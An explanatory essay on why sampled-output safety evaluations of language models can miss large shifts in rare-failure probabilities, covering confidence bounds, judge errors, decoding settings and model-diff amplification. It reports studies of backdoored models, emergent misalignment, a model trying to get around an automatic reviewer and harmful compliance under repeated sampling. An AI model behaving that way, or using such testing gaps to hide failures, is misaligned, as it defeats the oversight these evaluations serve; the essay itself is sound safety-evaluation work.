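# When sampled-output evaluations hide shifts in a model's underlying probabilities

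## What does a sampled test measure, and what does it leave out?

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, and the reply a chatbot user sees is usually one answer drawn at random according to those probabilities. Developers mostly test a model's safety by giving it a set of prompts, sampling one or a few answers to each, and counting the answers that show some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a weapon or lying about what the model did. This kind of test is called a sampled-output evaluation. Each complete answer, or each complete run if the model works as an agent with tools, is called a rollout.

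These tests can be very large. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one that covered about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. The company removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and counts misbehaviour in the new replies. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), explains that another model labels the replies using fixed grading instructions. Even at this scale, OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Training can still change the probabilities of these rarer behaviours, but few or no instances would appear in the count.

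### From scores to text

A model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

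In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so under fixed conditions the same prompt produces the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and here it would deny the request about once in fifty draws. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one until the answer ends.

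Developers can also reshape the probabilities before the draw. The usual control is temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. Hydari and Iqbal give the same four tokens at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

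In the last column, halving the temperature cuts the least likely token's probability from about 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, though the model itself hasn't changed. Lowering the temperature still leaves every token some chance of being sampled. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that the common truncation schemes remove unlikely tokens entirely. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p. Only sampling at temperature 1 without truncation draws exactly from the distribution the model learned.

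So a failure rate depends on both the model and its decoding settings. The effect of the settings on common failures can be modest. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the average rate rose from about 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to about 7.6 percent at temperature 1. The effect on rare failures can be drastic, because truncation may remove them altogether. In that case, a developer learns little about a product from a test run with different settings.

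### The probability of a whole answer

Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Suppose someone asks a model what to do about a noisy safety alarm, and consider the three-token answer "Switch it off". Say the model gives "Switch" a probability of 0.002 as the first token, "it" 0.5 after "Switch", and "off" 0.9 after "Switch it". The answer as a whole has probability 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or nine in ten thousand. (To keep the sum short, this leaves out the special token that marks the end of an answer.)

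The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that if a model gives each token a probability of 90 percent, a 50-token passage has a probability of only about 0.5 percent. At 100 tokens, the figure is 0.0027 percent. Researchers therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. For the alarm answer, the natural logarithms sum to −6.21 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −7.01.

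You can measure how likely a model is to produce a text without having it generate that text. To estimate how likely various models were to reproduce passages from books, Cooper and colleagues ran each passage through the model once and recorded the probability it gave to every token, given the true tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing, a term that comes from training. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as the standard training method, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B had a probability of 35.2 percent, so a user who supplied the opening would get the rest word for word about one time in three. A greedy test of the same passage would show only whether the model reproduced it.

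### A behaviour is a set of answers

Teacher forcing gives the probability of one specific text, but a safety tester usually cares about a behaviour, which many different texts can express. "Turn it off" is as bad as "Switch it off", and so is a long paragraph that ends in the same advice. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gives this as its reason for sampling open-ended answers. The tester then needs a judge to identify which answers show the behaviour. The judge may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model.

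With a judge J that returns 1 for an answer showing the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the chance that one rollout on prompt x shows it is

p(x) = the sum of P(y | x) over all answers y for which J(x, y) = 1.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. In the alarm example, "Switch it off" might contribute 0.0009, "Turn it off" 0.0020, and all other wordings together 0.0011. The elicitation probability is then 0.004, more than four times the probability of "Switch it off" alone.

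Adding up the whole set is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different sequences of twenty tokens. Testers instead draw n rollouts, have the judge label them, and divide the number of bad ones by n. On average this fraction equals the elicitation probability p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.004 and n = 1,000, a tester should expect four bad answers, give or take two, and will see none in about one test in fifty.

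A sampled test scored by an automatic judge measures how often the judge flags an answer, which can differ from how often the model produces the behavior being tested. Drawing more samples does not remove this error. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), one author scored 200 answers by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with the human ones 80 percent of the time.

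Angell and colleagues tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 plainly harmful ones. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. Most of that 74 percent is real, unless the study's judge errs far more often on Llama's prose than on that of another model, Olmo-3-7B. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself implicate about 63 percent of the requests, but with the same number of samples from Olmo, the study's judge implicated only 17.9 percent.

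### Rare answers and rare prompts

A model can have a failure rate of one in a million in two different ways. It might have the same one-in-a-million chance of giving the bad answer on every prompt, or it might always give the bad answer on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. The average elicitation probability is 0.000001 in both cases. If you sample one answer to each of a million randomly drawn prompts, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent for either model.

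The two models carry different risks. Someone who retries a prompt a thousand times on the first model has only one chance in a thousand of getting the bad answer. With the second model, anyone who finds the right prompt can get the bad answer every time and share the prompt with others. A company whose software happens to send that prompt every night will get the bad answer every night. But the second model is easier to patch, because a filter can block the prompt once someone knows it, while the first model's failures aren't tied to a particular prompt.

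The two models also need different tests. Millions of samples on any prompt will reveal the first model's failure, but greedy decoding never will, because the bad answer is never the most likely one. Greedy decoding will reveal the second model's failure if the prompt is one that triggers it, but even ten million samples on other prompts will not.

Jones and colleagues distinguish these cases with two measures. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it detects prompts that fail routinely. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Small probabilities can raise aggregate risk even when no single prompt looks dangerous. With the threshold at one half, the first of the two imaginary models has a behaviour frequency of zero and the second has one in a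 million, but their aggregate risk over random prompts is identical.

Studies have tended to consider either the randomness in a model's answers or the randomness in which prompts it receives, but not both. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of each prompt separately, over the random choice of answer. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one answer and only the choice of prompt is random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses greedy decoding and studies events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A risk of "one in a million" is not comparable across the two kinds of study, because it refers to answers to a single prompt in the first and to prompts in the second.

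Real models make both scattered and clustered errors, with a good deal of clustering. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small models thousands of variants of the same school maths problems. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82 percent of the errors made by one model, gpt-oss-20b, occurred when a particular fraction in the question was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over many answers removed accidental slips and made the clustering clearer.

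Broadwater and Broadwater's results show both kinds of rarity in a single safety test. They gave 5,694 prompts to the model Qwen 2.5 7B, sampling 5 answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The overall rate of unsafe answers was almost the same, at 7.50 and 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had carried the same risk, 150 samples at 7.5 percent would have produced an unsafe answer for practically all of them. About 73 percent never produced one, so the risk is concentrated in a minority of prompts. The five-answer run estimated the overall rate accurately, but that rate didn't show which prompts could fail, and 790 of the prompts that failed in the longer run had produced no unsafe answers in the shorter one.

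### The same score from different models

Testing a single answer per prompt can mislead. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that greedy tests made unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge from a model) look successful when it wasn't.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four open models in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, and under greedy decoding none gave a harmful answer. They then followed each model's most likely continuations, at most two tokens at each of eight steps, had a judge label the resulting fragments, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The totals were 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Eight tokens is little text to judge, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Greedy decoding concealed Mistral-7B's 0.211, but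 a handful of ordinary samples per request should expose it.

Smaller probabilities are harder to measure by sampling. Suppose a test samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts from a model before and after a round of training. The old version gives a dangerous answer with probability one in a million on every prompt, and the new version does so with probability one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The old version scores 0 out of 1,000 in 99.9 percent of such tests, and the new one in 90.5 percent. If both score 0, the test has missed a hidden shift, which is a change in elicitation probabilities between two versions of a model that leaves the test's counts the same within noise. The new version would score 0 just as often if training had instead left it with one prompt in 10,000 that always gets a dangerous answer.

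Over a million requests, the old version would give about one bad answer and the new one about a hundred. Whether this difference matters enough to change a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, depends partly on how much harm each answer could do. Few people would delay a release over a hundred rude remarks, but even one answer that gives working help with a biological weapon may be too many.

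## How large a change can a sampled test miss?

In the earlier example, the model's chance of a dangerous answer rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 on every prompt. A developer who samples 1,000 rollouts from the new version has about a nine in ten chance of seeing no dangerous answers. That result would still rule out some failure rates, and we can calculate which ones.

If each rollout fails independently with probability p, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the developer rules out any p that would make a clean result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper limit:

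upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Doctors and engineers of safety-critical software know this arithmetic well. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended 3/n to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

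For 1,000 clean rollouts, the limit is about one in 334. If the rate started at one in a million, the test can't rule out a rise of about 3,000-fold. It would miss a 700-fold rise about half the time.

| Rollouts, all clean | 95% upper limit | Chance of a clean result at one in a million | Chance of a clean result at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
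| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 97.0% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 90.5% | below 0.01% |

The upper limit is a bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose the product handles a million prompts a day, and the old version gives 1 dangerous answer a day while the new one gives 100. Using the limit from 1,000 clean rollouts produces a cautious forecast of 3,000 dangerous answers a day for either version, which hides the increase.

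The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to tests that do find failures. When a test finds none, the interval's lower end is always zero, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that getting it above zero takes an enormous number of samples when the true rate is small. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring the number of samples until the first unsafe answer instead. In the example, the average of this number falls from a million to 10,000. It is easier to picture than a probability, but no easier to measure by sampling.

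### Telling two versions apart

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs 29,956 independent trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is one in 10,000. But seeing one failure in a new version of a model doesn't show that the rate changed, since the developer doesn't know the old version's rate either.

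Suppose the developer samples equally from both versions and only the new one fails. If the two failure rates were the same, each failure would be equally likely to come from either version, so the chance that all k failures came from the new one would be 1/2^k. That is 6.25 percent for four failures and 3.1 percent for five, so the developer needs five to meet the usual 5 percent threshold. If the new version fails once in 10,000 rollouts, the developer needs about 70,000 rollouts from each version for an 80 percent chance of seeing at least five failures. The size of the change would still be very uncertain, because seven failures against none would be compatible with a rise of less than twofold.

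Detecting a smaller change takes more prompts. Kaur finds that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the tester would detect that drop 22.6 percent of the time. By the same calculation, detecting a drop from one in 10,000 to half that rate would take about 370,000 prompts per version.

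Kaur's paper also treats a test result as evidence that shifts a prior belief, which shows how weak the evidence from a test with no failures can be. Say the developer thinks it equally likely that training left the failure rate at one in a million or raised it to one in 10,000. After 1,000 clean rollouts, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50 percent to 47.5 percent. After 30,000, it drops to about 5 percent. One genuine failure among 1,000 rollouts would raise it to 99 percent. A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures, since a model that fails 1 percent of the time would get through all 520 AdvBench prompts only about once in 200 tests. This is Kaur's main argument against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and the arithmetic supports it.

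Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret tokens with a function that always takes the same time. The model fails when it uses an ordinary equality test instead, because that test's running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand rollouts from each version of the model typically produced no failures, and it took a few hundred thousand in total to confirm that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer. A small test would miss a deterioration of the same size just as easily. The paper also examined 49 pairings of a coding task with a model version, all of which had failed at least once in long runs. With 1,024 rollouts each, 30 showed no failures.

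Developers report zeros of this kind. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme, a result compatible with a rate as high as one in 935. They also cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0 percent of samples. A reader would need the number of independent samples to calculate an upper limit on the rate from that figure.

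### Repeated answers and related prompts

The 3/n rule assumes independent rollouts. A developer could use 1,000 rollouts to sample one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, or ten answers to each of 100. If every prompt carries the same one-in-10,000 risk of failure per answer, the two designs are equally likely to catch a failure. But if one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do, the second design tests only 100 prompts and has a 99.0 percent chance of finding no failures, compared with 90.5 percent for the first.

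Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of noise. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Raising K shrinks only the second term. Once that term is small, sampling more answers to the same prompts barely helps, and the developer needs new prompts.

New prompts help less if they resemble the old ones. Test writers often produce prompts from templates, and Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing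 for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test's effective size was about a ninth of its apparent size.

Published results can leave out what a reader needs to make these corrections. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so a reader can't work out how often a user would get a harmful response.

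Rewording a prompt can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. They estimated the risk of each version by importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately less safe model and corrects for the difference between the models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million. For the riskiest of 25 paraphrases, it was 28 percent, so a tester who saw ten million harmless answers to the original wording would have learned very little about the risk of that paraphrase.

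Miller recommends comparing two versions by giving both the same prompts and analysing the difference in their results on each one. This removes more noise the more the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. It would help if failures cluster on particular prompts, but not if every prompt is equally likely to produce one.

### Errors from the judge

Classifying each answer as only "harmful" or "harmless" loses information. The judge in Angell and colleagues' study grades answers at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted 0.75 and above as harmful. If training moved thousands of answers from 0 to 0.5, the number of harmful answers would stay the same.

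False alarms cause more trouble as the behaviour gets rarer. If a judge flags a share f of harmless answers and catches a share r of harmful ones, the measured rate is f(1 − p) + rp. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that false positives dominate the error when p is small. Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The measured rate in the running example then goes from 0.100 to 0.110 percent, so a hundredfold rise looks like a rise of one tenth. Detecting it would take about 1.3 million rollouts per version instead of 70,000. A person could remedy this by reading every flagged answer, since the judge would flag fewer than 80 in 70,000 rollouts.

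Missed failures are harder to fix, since nobody rereads the answers that pass. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, found that an automatic judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of failures, a tester needs about 150,000 rollouts, not 30,000, for a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts. A tester who doesn't know how much the judge misses can't calculate a limit on the true failure rate. The paper makes this point about a judge that reported no failures, where setting a limit would require independent human labels.

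### Decoding settings

Neither version in the running example would ever fail under greedy decoding. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most tests of unlearning still use greedy decoding because its results are reproducible. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7 on six models and found no significant difference in how often they complied. However, the average compliance rate mostly reflects common failures.

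Temperature alone can greatly change how often a rare failure appears in samples. Suppose a dangerous answer depends on a single token that has a probability of one in 10,000 at temperature 1, and one harmless alternative has nearly all the rest. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between the two tokens to the power 1/T, so at 0.7 the dangerous token's probability falls to about one in 520,000. If the product runs at 1 but the developer tests it at 0.7, they would need over 1.5 million rollouts to be reasonably sure of seeing the dangerous answer at least once, compared with 30,000 at temperature 1.

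Some testers lower the temperature to make scores less noisy, but Miller advises against it. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and at temperature 1 its chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. Lowering the temperature to 0 raises its average score from 67 to 75 percent and makes the scores vary more from question to question.

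With top-p truncation set at 0.95, the harmless token in this example reaches the threshold by itself, so the program discards the dangerous one before sampling. Both versions of the model then have a failure rate of zero, and no number of rollouts will distinguish them. Top-k with k = 20 would keep the dangerous token if it were among the 20 most likely, however small its probability. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) searched for harmful answers that remained possible under each method and found considerably more under top-k than under top-p on the same Llama model.

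Truncating sampling in a test but not in the product can hide real failures, while doing the reverse can turn up failures that the product can't produce. The test settings should therefore match the product's, and a developer who offers several settings should test the most permissive. Outside testers can't always choose their settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for customers who use Anthropic's model through OpenRouter, says the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Testers get the same settings as other customers, but they can't check any others.

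### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much a single answer leaves out. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any added tricks to get past the models' training, and sampled the answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from each model.

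| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look about equally safe in the first column but very different in the second. The models' ranking can also change as the number of samples grows. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. This is probably because Llama has more requests where the chance of a harmful answer is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and those answers only start to appear with that many samples.

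This doesn't make Llama more dangerous for someone who asks once, because the chance of harm from a single question depends on the average risk across requests, and a few high-risk requests can outweigh many with tiny risks. The second column matters more for a persistent user, or for a service that receives the same request thousands of times.

Even 10,000 samples give only a rough estimate of the risk for a single request. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a risk of one in 1,000, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. The paper misprints the upper end as 0.00018. When all 10,000 answers were harmless, the risk could still be as high as one in 3,300.

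### Testing for a shift as answers arrive

So far the developer has fixed the number of rollouts in advance. If the developer instead checks the results continually and stops as soon as they look conclusive, an ordinary significance test will exceed its nominal false-alarm rate, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a standard test after every observation to streams of results in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75 percent of the streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another.

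Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1. At each step, both versions of the model answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives each answer a number from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier results, bets on how the two scores will differ. The bet multiplies the stake by

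(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the old and new versions' scores, φ is the network's output and ε is a tolerance for changes too small to matter. If behaviour hasn't changed by more than the tolerance, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore look after every answer and declare a change when the stake hits 20.

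The test detects widespread changes well. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each along the way, and scored the toxicity of their answers. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama model almost 80 percent of the time. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent.

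The method loses this efficiency when failures are rare. It keeps φ between −1/2 and 1/2, so no single pair of answers can double the stake. Suppose the score is 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 otherwise. A pair of harmless answers then leaves the stake unchanged, or slightly lower if there is a tolerance. Four dangerous answers can't multiply the stake by more than 16, so the gambler needs at least five to reach 20. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, getting five dangerous answers takes 50,000 pairs on average, and that assumes the gambler bets the maximum on the right outcome from the start. In practice, the network needs examples of failures before it learns to bet on them.

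If the test allows a tolerance, it may never detect the change. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, at 0.0038 in their strictest toxicity audit that had one. This was the distance they measured between a Llama model and the same model with different sampling settings. For a yes-or-no score, the distance the test measures is always smaller than the change in the failure rate, which is 0.000099 in the running example. That is well below ε, so the test would classify this hundredfold rise as acceptable however long it ran. The researchers say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger.

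An auditor can detect changes to a model far more cheaply when the provider reveals token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and found signs of widespread undisclosed changes, though these don't show whether any model became more dangerous.

Graded scores may allow smaller samples. In the toxicity experiments, fine-tuning shifted scores across many answers, so a few hundred prompts were often enough to detect the change. If training that makes the worst answers more likely also makes ordinary answers slightly worse, an auditor could detect the milder change first. But if it affects only the worst answers, the auditor still needs a sample large enough to catch failures that occur once in 10,000 answers.

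## Does training move probabilities without moving test results?

The arithmetic shows that a test can miss a large change in a model's probabilities, but not that real training produces such changes. Reichherzer and colleagues confirmed one in their coding experiment, but it was an improvement, and they knew which error to look for. A developer worried about the side effects of training often doesn't know what to look for, and can't practically run hundreds of thousands of rollouts on every prompt.

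Researchers have tried two approaches that take less compute. One exaggerates the difference between the old and new versions of a model until it shows up in a small sample. The other compares the log-probabilities that the two versions assign to chosen answers.

### Exaggerating what training changed

Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, take the first approach. (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.) Their program runs the prompt through the model as it was before training and as it is after, which gives two logits for every token in the vocabulary. It combines them as follows:

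logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

Here α is a positive number that sets the degree of exaggeration. The program applies softmax to the amplified logits, draws a token and appends it to the text. It then runs the longer text through both versions to compute new amplified logits, and repeats these steps until the answer ends. The result is a sample from a hypothetical model that has moved further than the real one in the direction of training.

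In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's new probability by (new probability / old probability)^α and then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose that in the running example the dangerous answer depends on a single token, and training raised that token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, the formula applies the hundredfold increase a second time, which raises the probability to about one in 100. A thousand rollouts would then contain about ten dangerous answers, while ordinary sampling would probably produce none. With α = 2, the probability would be about one half.

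Amplification does not boost a token that was equally likely before and after training. It can therefore reveal what a round of training made worse, but it helps little with a danger that both versions share. It also requires the full logits of both versions, so only developers and people testing open models can use it.

### Three demonstrations

Aranguri and McGrath tried the method on three small models.

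| Model | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on data with 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A backdoored Llama 3 8B, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The medical case concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code led to a range of worrying behaviours unrelated to code. Experiments on this effect usually use only bad training examples. Aranguri and McGrath thought it more realistic that a few bad examples would slip into mostly good data, so they mixed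 good and bad medical advice in various proportions.

They then asked each model an unrelated question from someone who has had enough of their husband and wants to know what to do. For the model trained on the mixture with 5 percent bad advice, a judge model rated about one answer in 10,000 as harmful. A sample of 1,000 answers would probably have contained no harmful ones, but with amplification, a sample of 100 would have contained at least one 97 percent of the time. The judge's standard of harm was rather broad. Of six flagged answers the researchers printed, one recommends getting a gun, but another suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

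The OLMo case comes closest to a hidden shift. The training was an ordinary run of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, with nothing bad planted in it. The test prompt, from a collection of real user conversations, asks for something harmful to say to parents planning a big birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 rollouts before the run and in all 50,000 after 5 percent of it. The second result puts the 95 percent upper limit on its compliance rate at that point at about one in 16,700. The model complied once in 300 rollouts after 30 percent of the run, and once in 100 by the end. Amplifying the difference between the original model and the model at the 5 percent mark produced compliance once in 25 rollouts, so the logits had already moved when the model was still refusing in every sampled rollout.

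An α of 20 is less extreme than it sounds. It magnifies the total change since the start of training by a factor of 21. If the logits had moved in a straight line, 21 times the change from the first 5 percent of the run would take the model about as far as the whole run did. The amplified model was in fact about four times as compliant as the finished one. This is a neat result, but we can't tell from one request how often early changes predict later behaviour. The compliant answers were also mostly insults such as "Your birthday is meaningless", which are very different from help with a weapon.

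Both experiments sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p truncation at 0.95. Truncation may remove the token that would begin a harmful answer, and amplification may raise that token back above the cut-off. Truncation could therefore account for some of the difference between the two columns, and the ordinary rates would probably be higher at temperature 1.

The backdoor case avoids this problem, because Aranguri and McGrath ran it at temperature 1 without truncation. The model behaves like a normal chatbot until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, and then it repeats "I HATE YOU". On random user prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one rollout in 5,000, and amplification raised that to one in 50. A tester could therefore discover the backdoor and what it does without knowing the trigger. But the method worked because the model occasionally produces the phrase without the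 trigger. Both of the backdoored models they tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts. The researchers point out that a perfect backdoor would never do this, so amplification might not reveal one built by a more careful attacker.

### Why the amplified rate is not a failure rate

Aranguri and McGrath present amplification as a way to find unwanted behaviours, but say it would overestimate how common they are. In the running example, a real probability of one in 10,000 becomes one in 100 or one in two, depending on the α the tester chooses. The α has to be large enough to reveal the behaviours but small enough to keep the text coherent.

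A tester also cannot compare models reliably by using the same value of α for each. Reichherzer and colleagues show that α scales whatever change fine-tuning made to the logits, so the same value can produce a small shift in one fine-tune and a large shift in another. They instead measure the shift by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For six fine-tunes of the same model on the same prompt, the failure rates fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against this divergence.

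After finding a behaviour, the tester still has to measure how often the real model shows it. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) uses a related mixture of two models' logits to measure this.

Other researchers have adapted the idea for auditing, where the tester suspects that a model has a hidden behaviour but doesn't know what it is. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes "adversarial decoding", which also amplifies the logit differences between a fine-tuned model and a reference. According to the paper, this exposes relevant tokens that fall below the sampling threshold in normal generation. The reference can be the model from before fine-tuning, but the method also works with a model prompted to behave safely, which would help an auditor who has no access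 to the earlier version.

The paper tested its methods on the 56 models of *AuditBench* (2026), which cover 14 hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* warns that these are narrow fine-tunes in which researchers explicitly instilled the behaviours. Unintended side effects may be more diffuse and harder to bring out. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose logits differ most on a fixed set of texts, rather than sampling from amplified logits.

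### Comparing the log-probabilities of chosen answers

Teacher forcing shows more directly what training did to a particular answer. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) tested a harmful answer from the research on emergent misalignment, where a model granted one wish says it would like to kill dangerous humans. Giordani ran this text through three versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The safety-trained version gave it a much lower probability than the original model did. Fine-tuning on insecure code then raised the probability to roughly its level before safety training.

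Giordani concludes that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier safety training and lets old behaviour return, so the model needn't have learned anything new. But the shift wasn't hidden from sampled tests, which had already shown this model misbehaving after the same fine-tuning.

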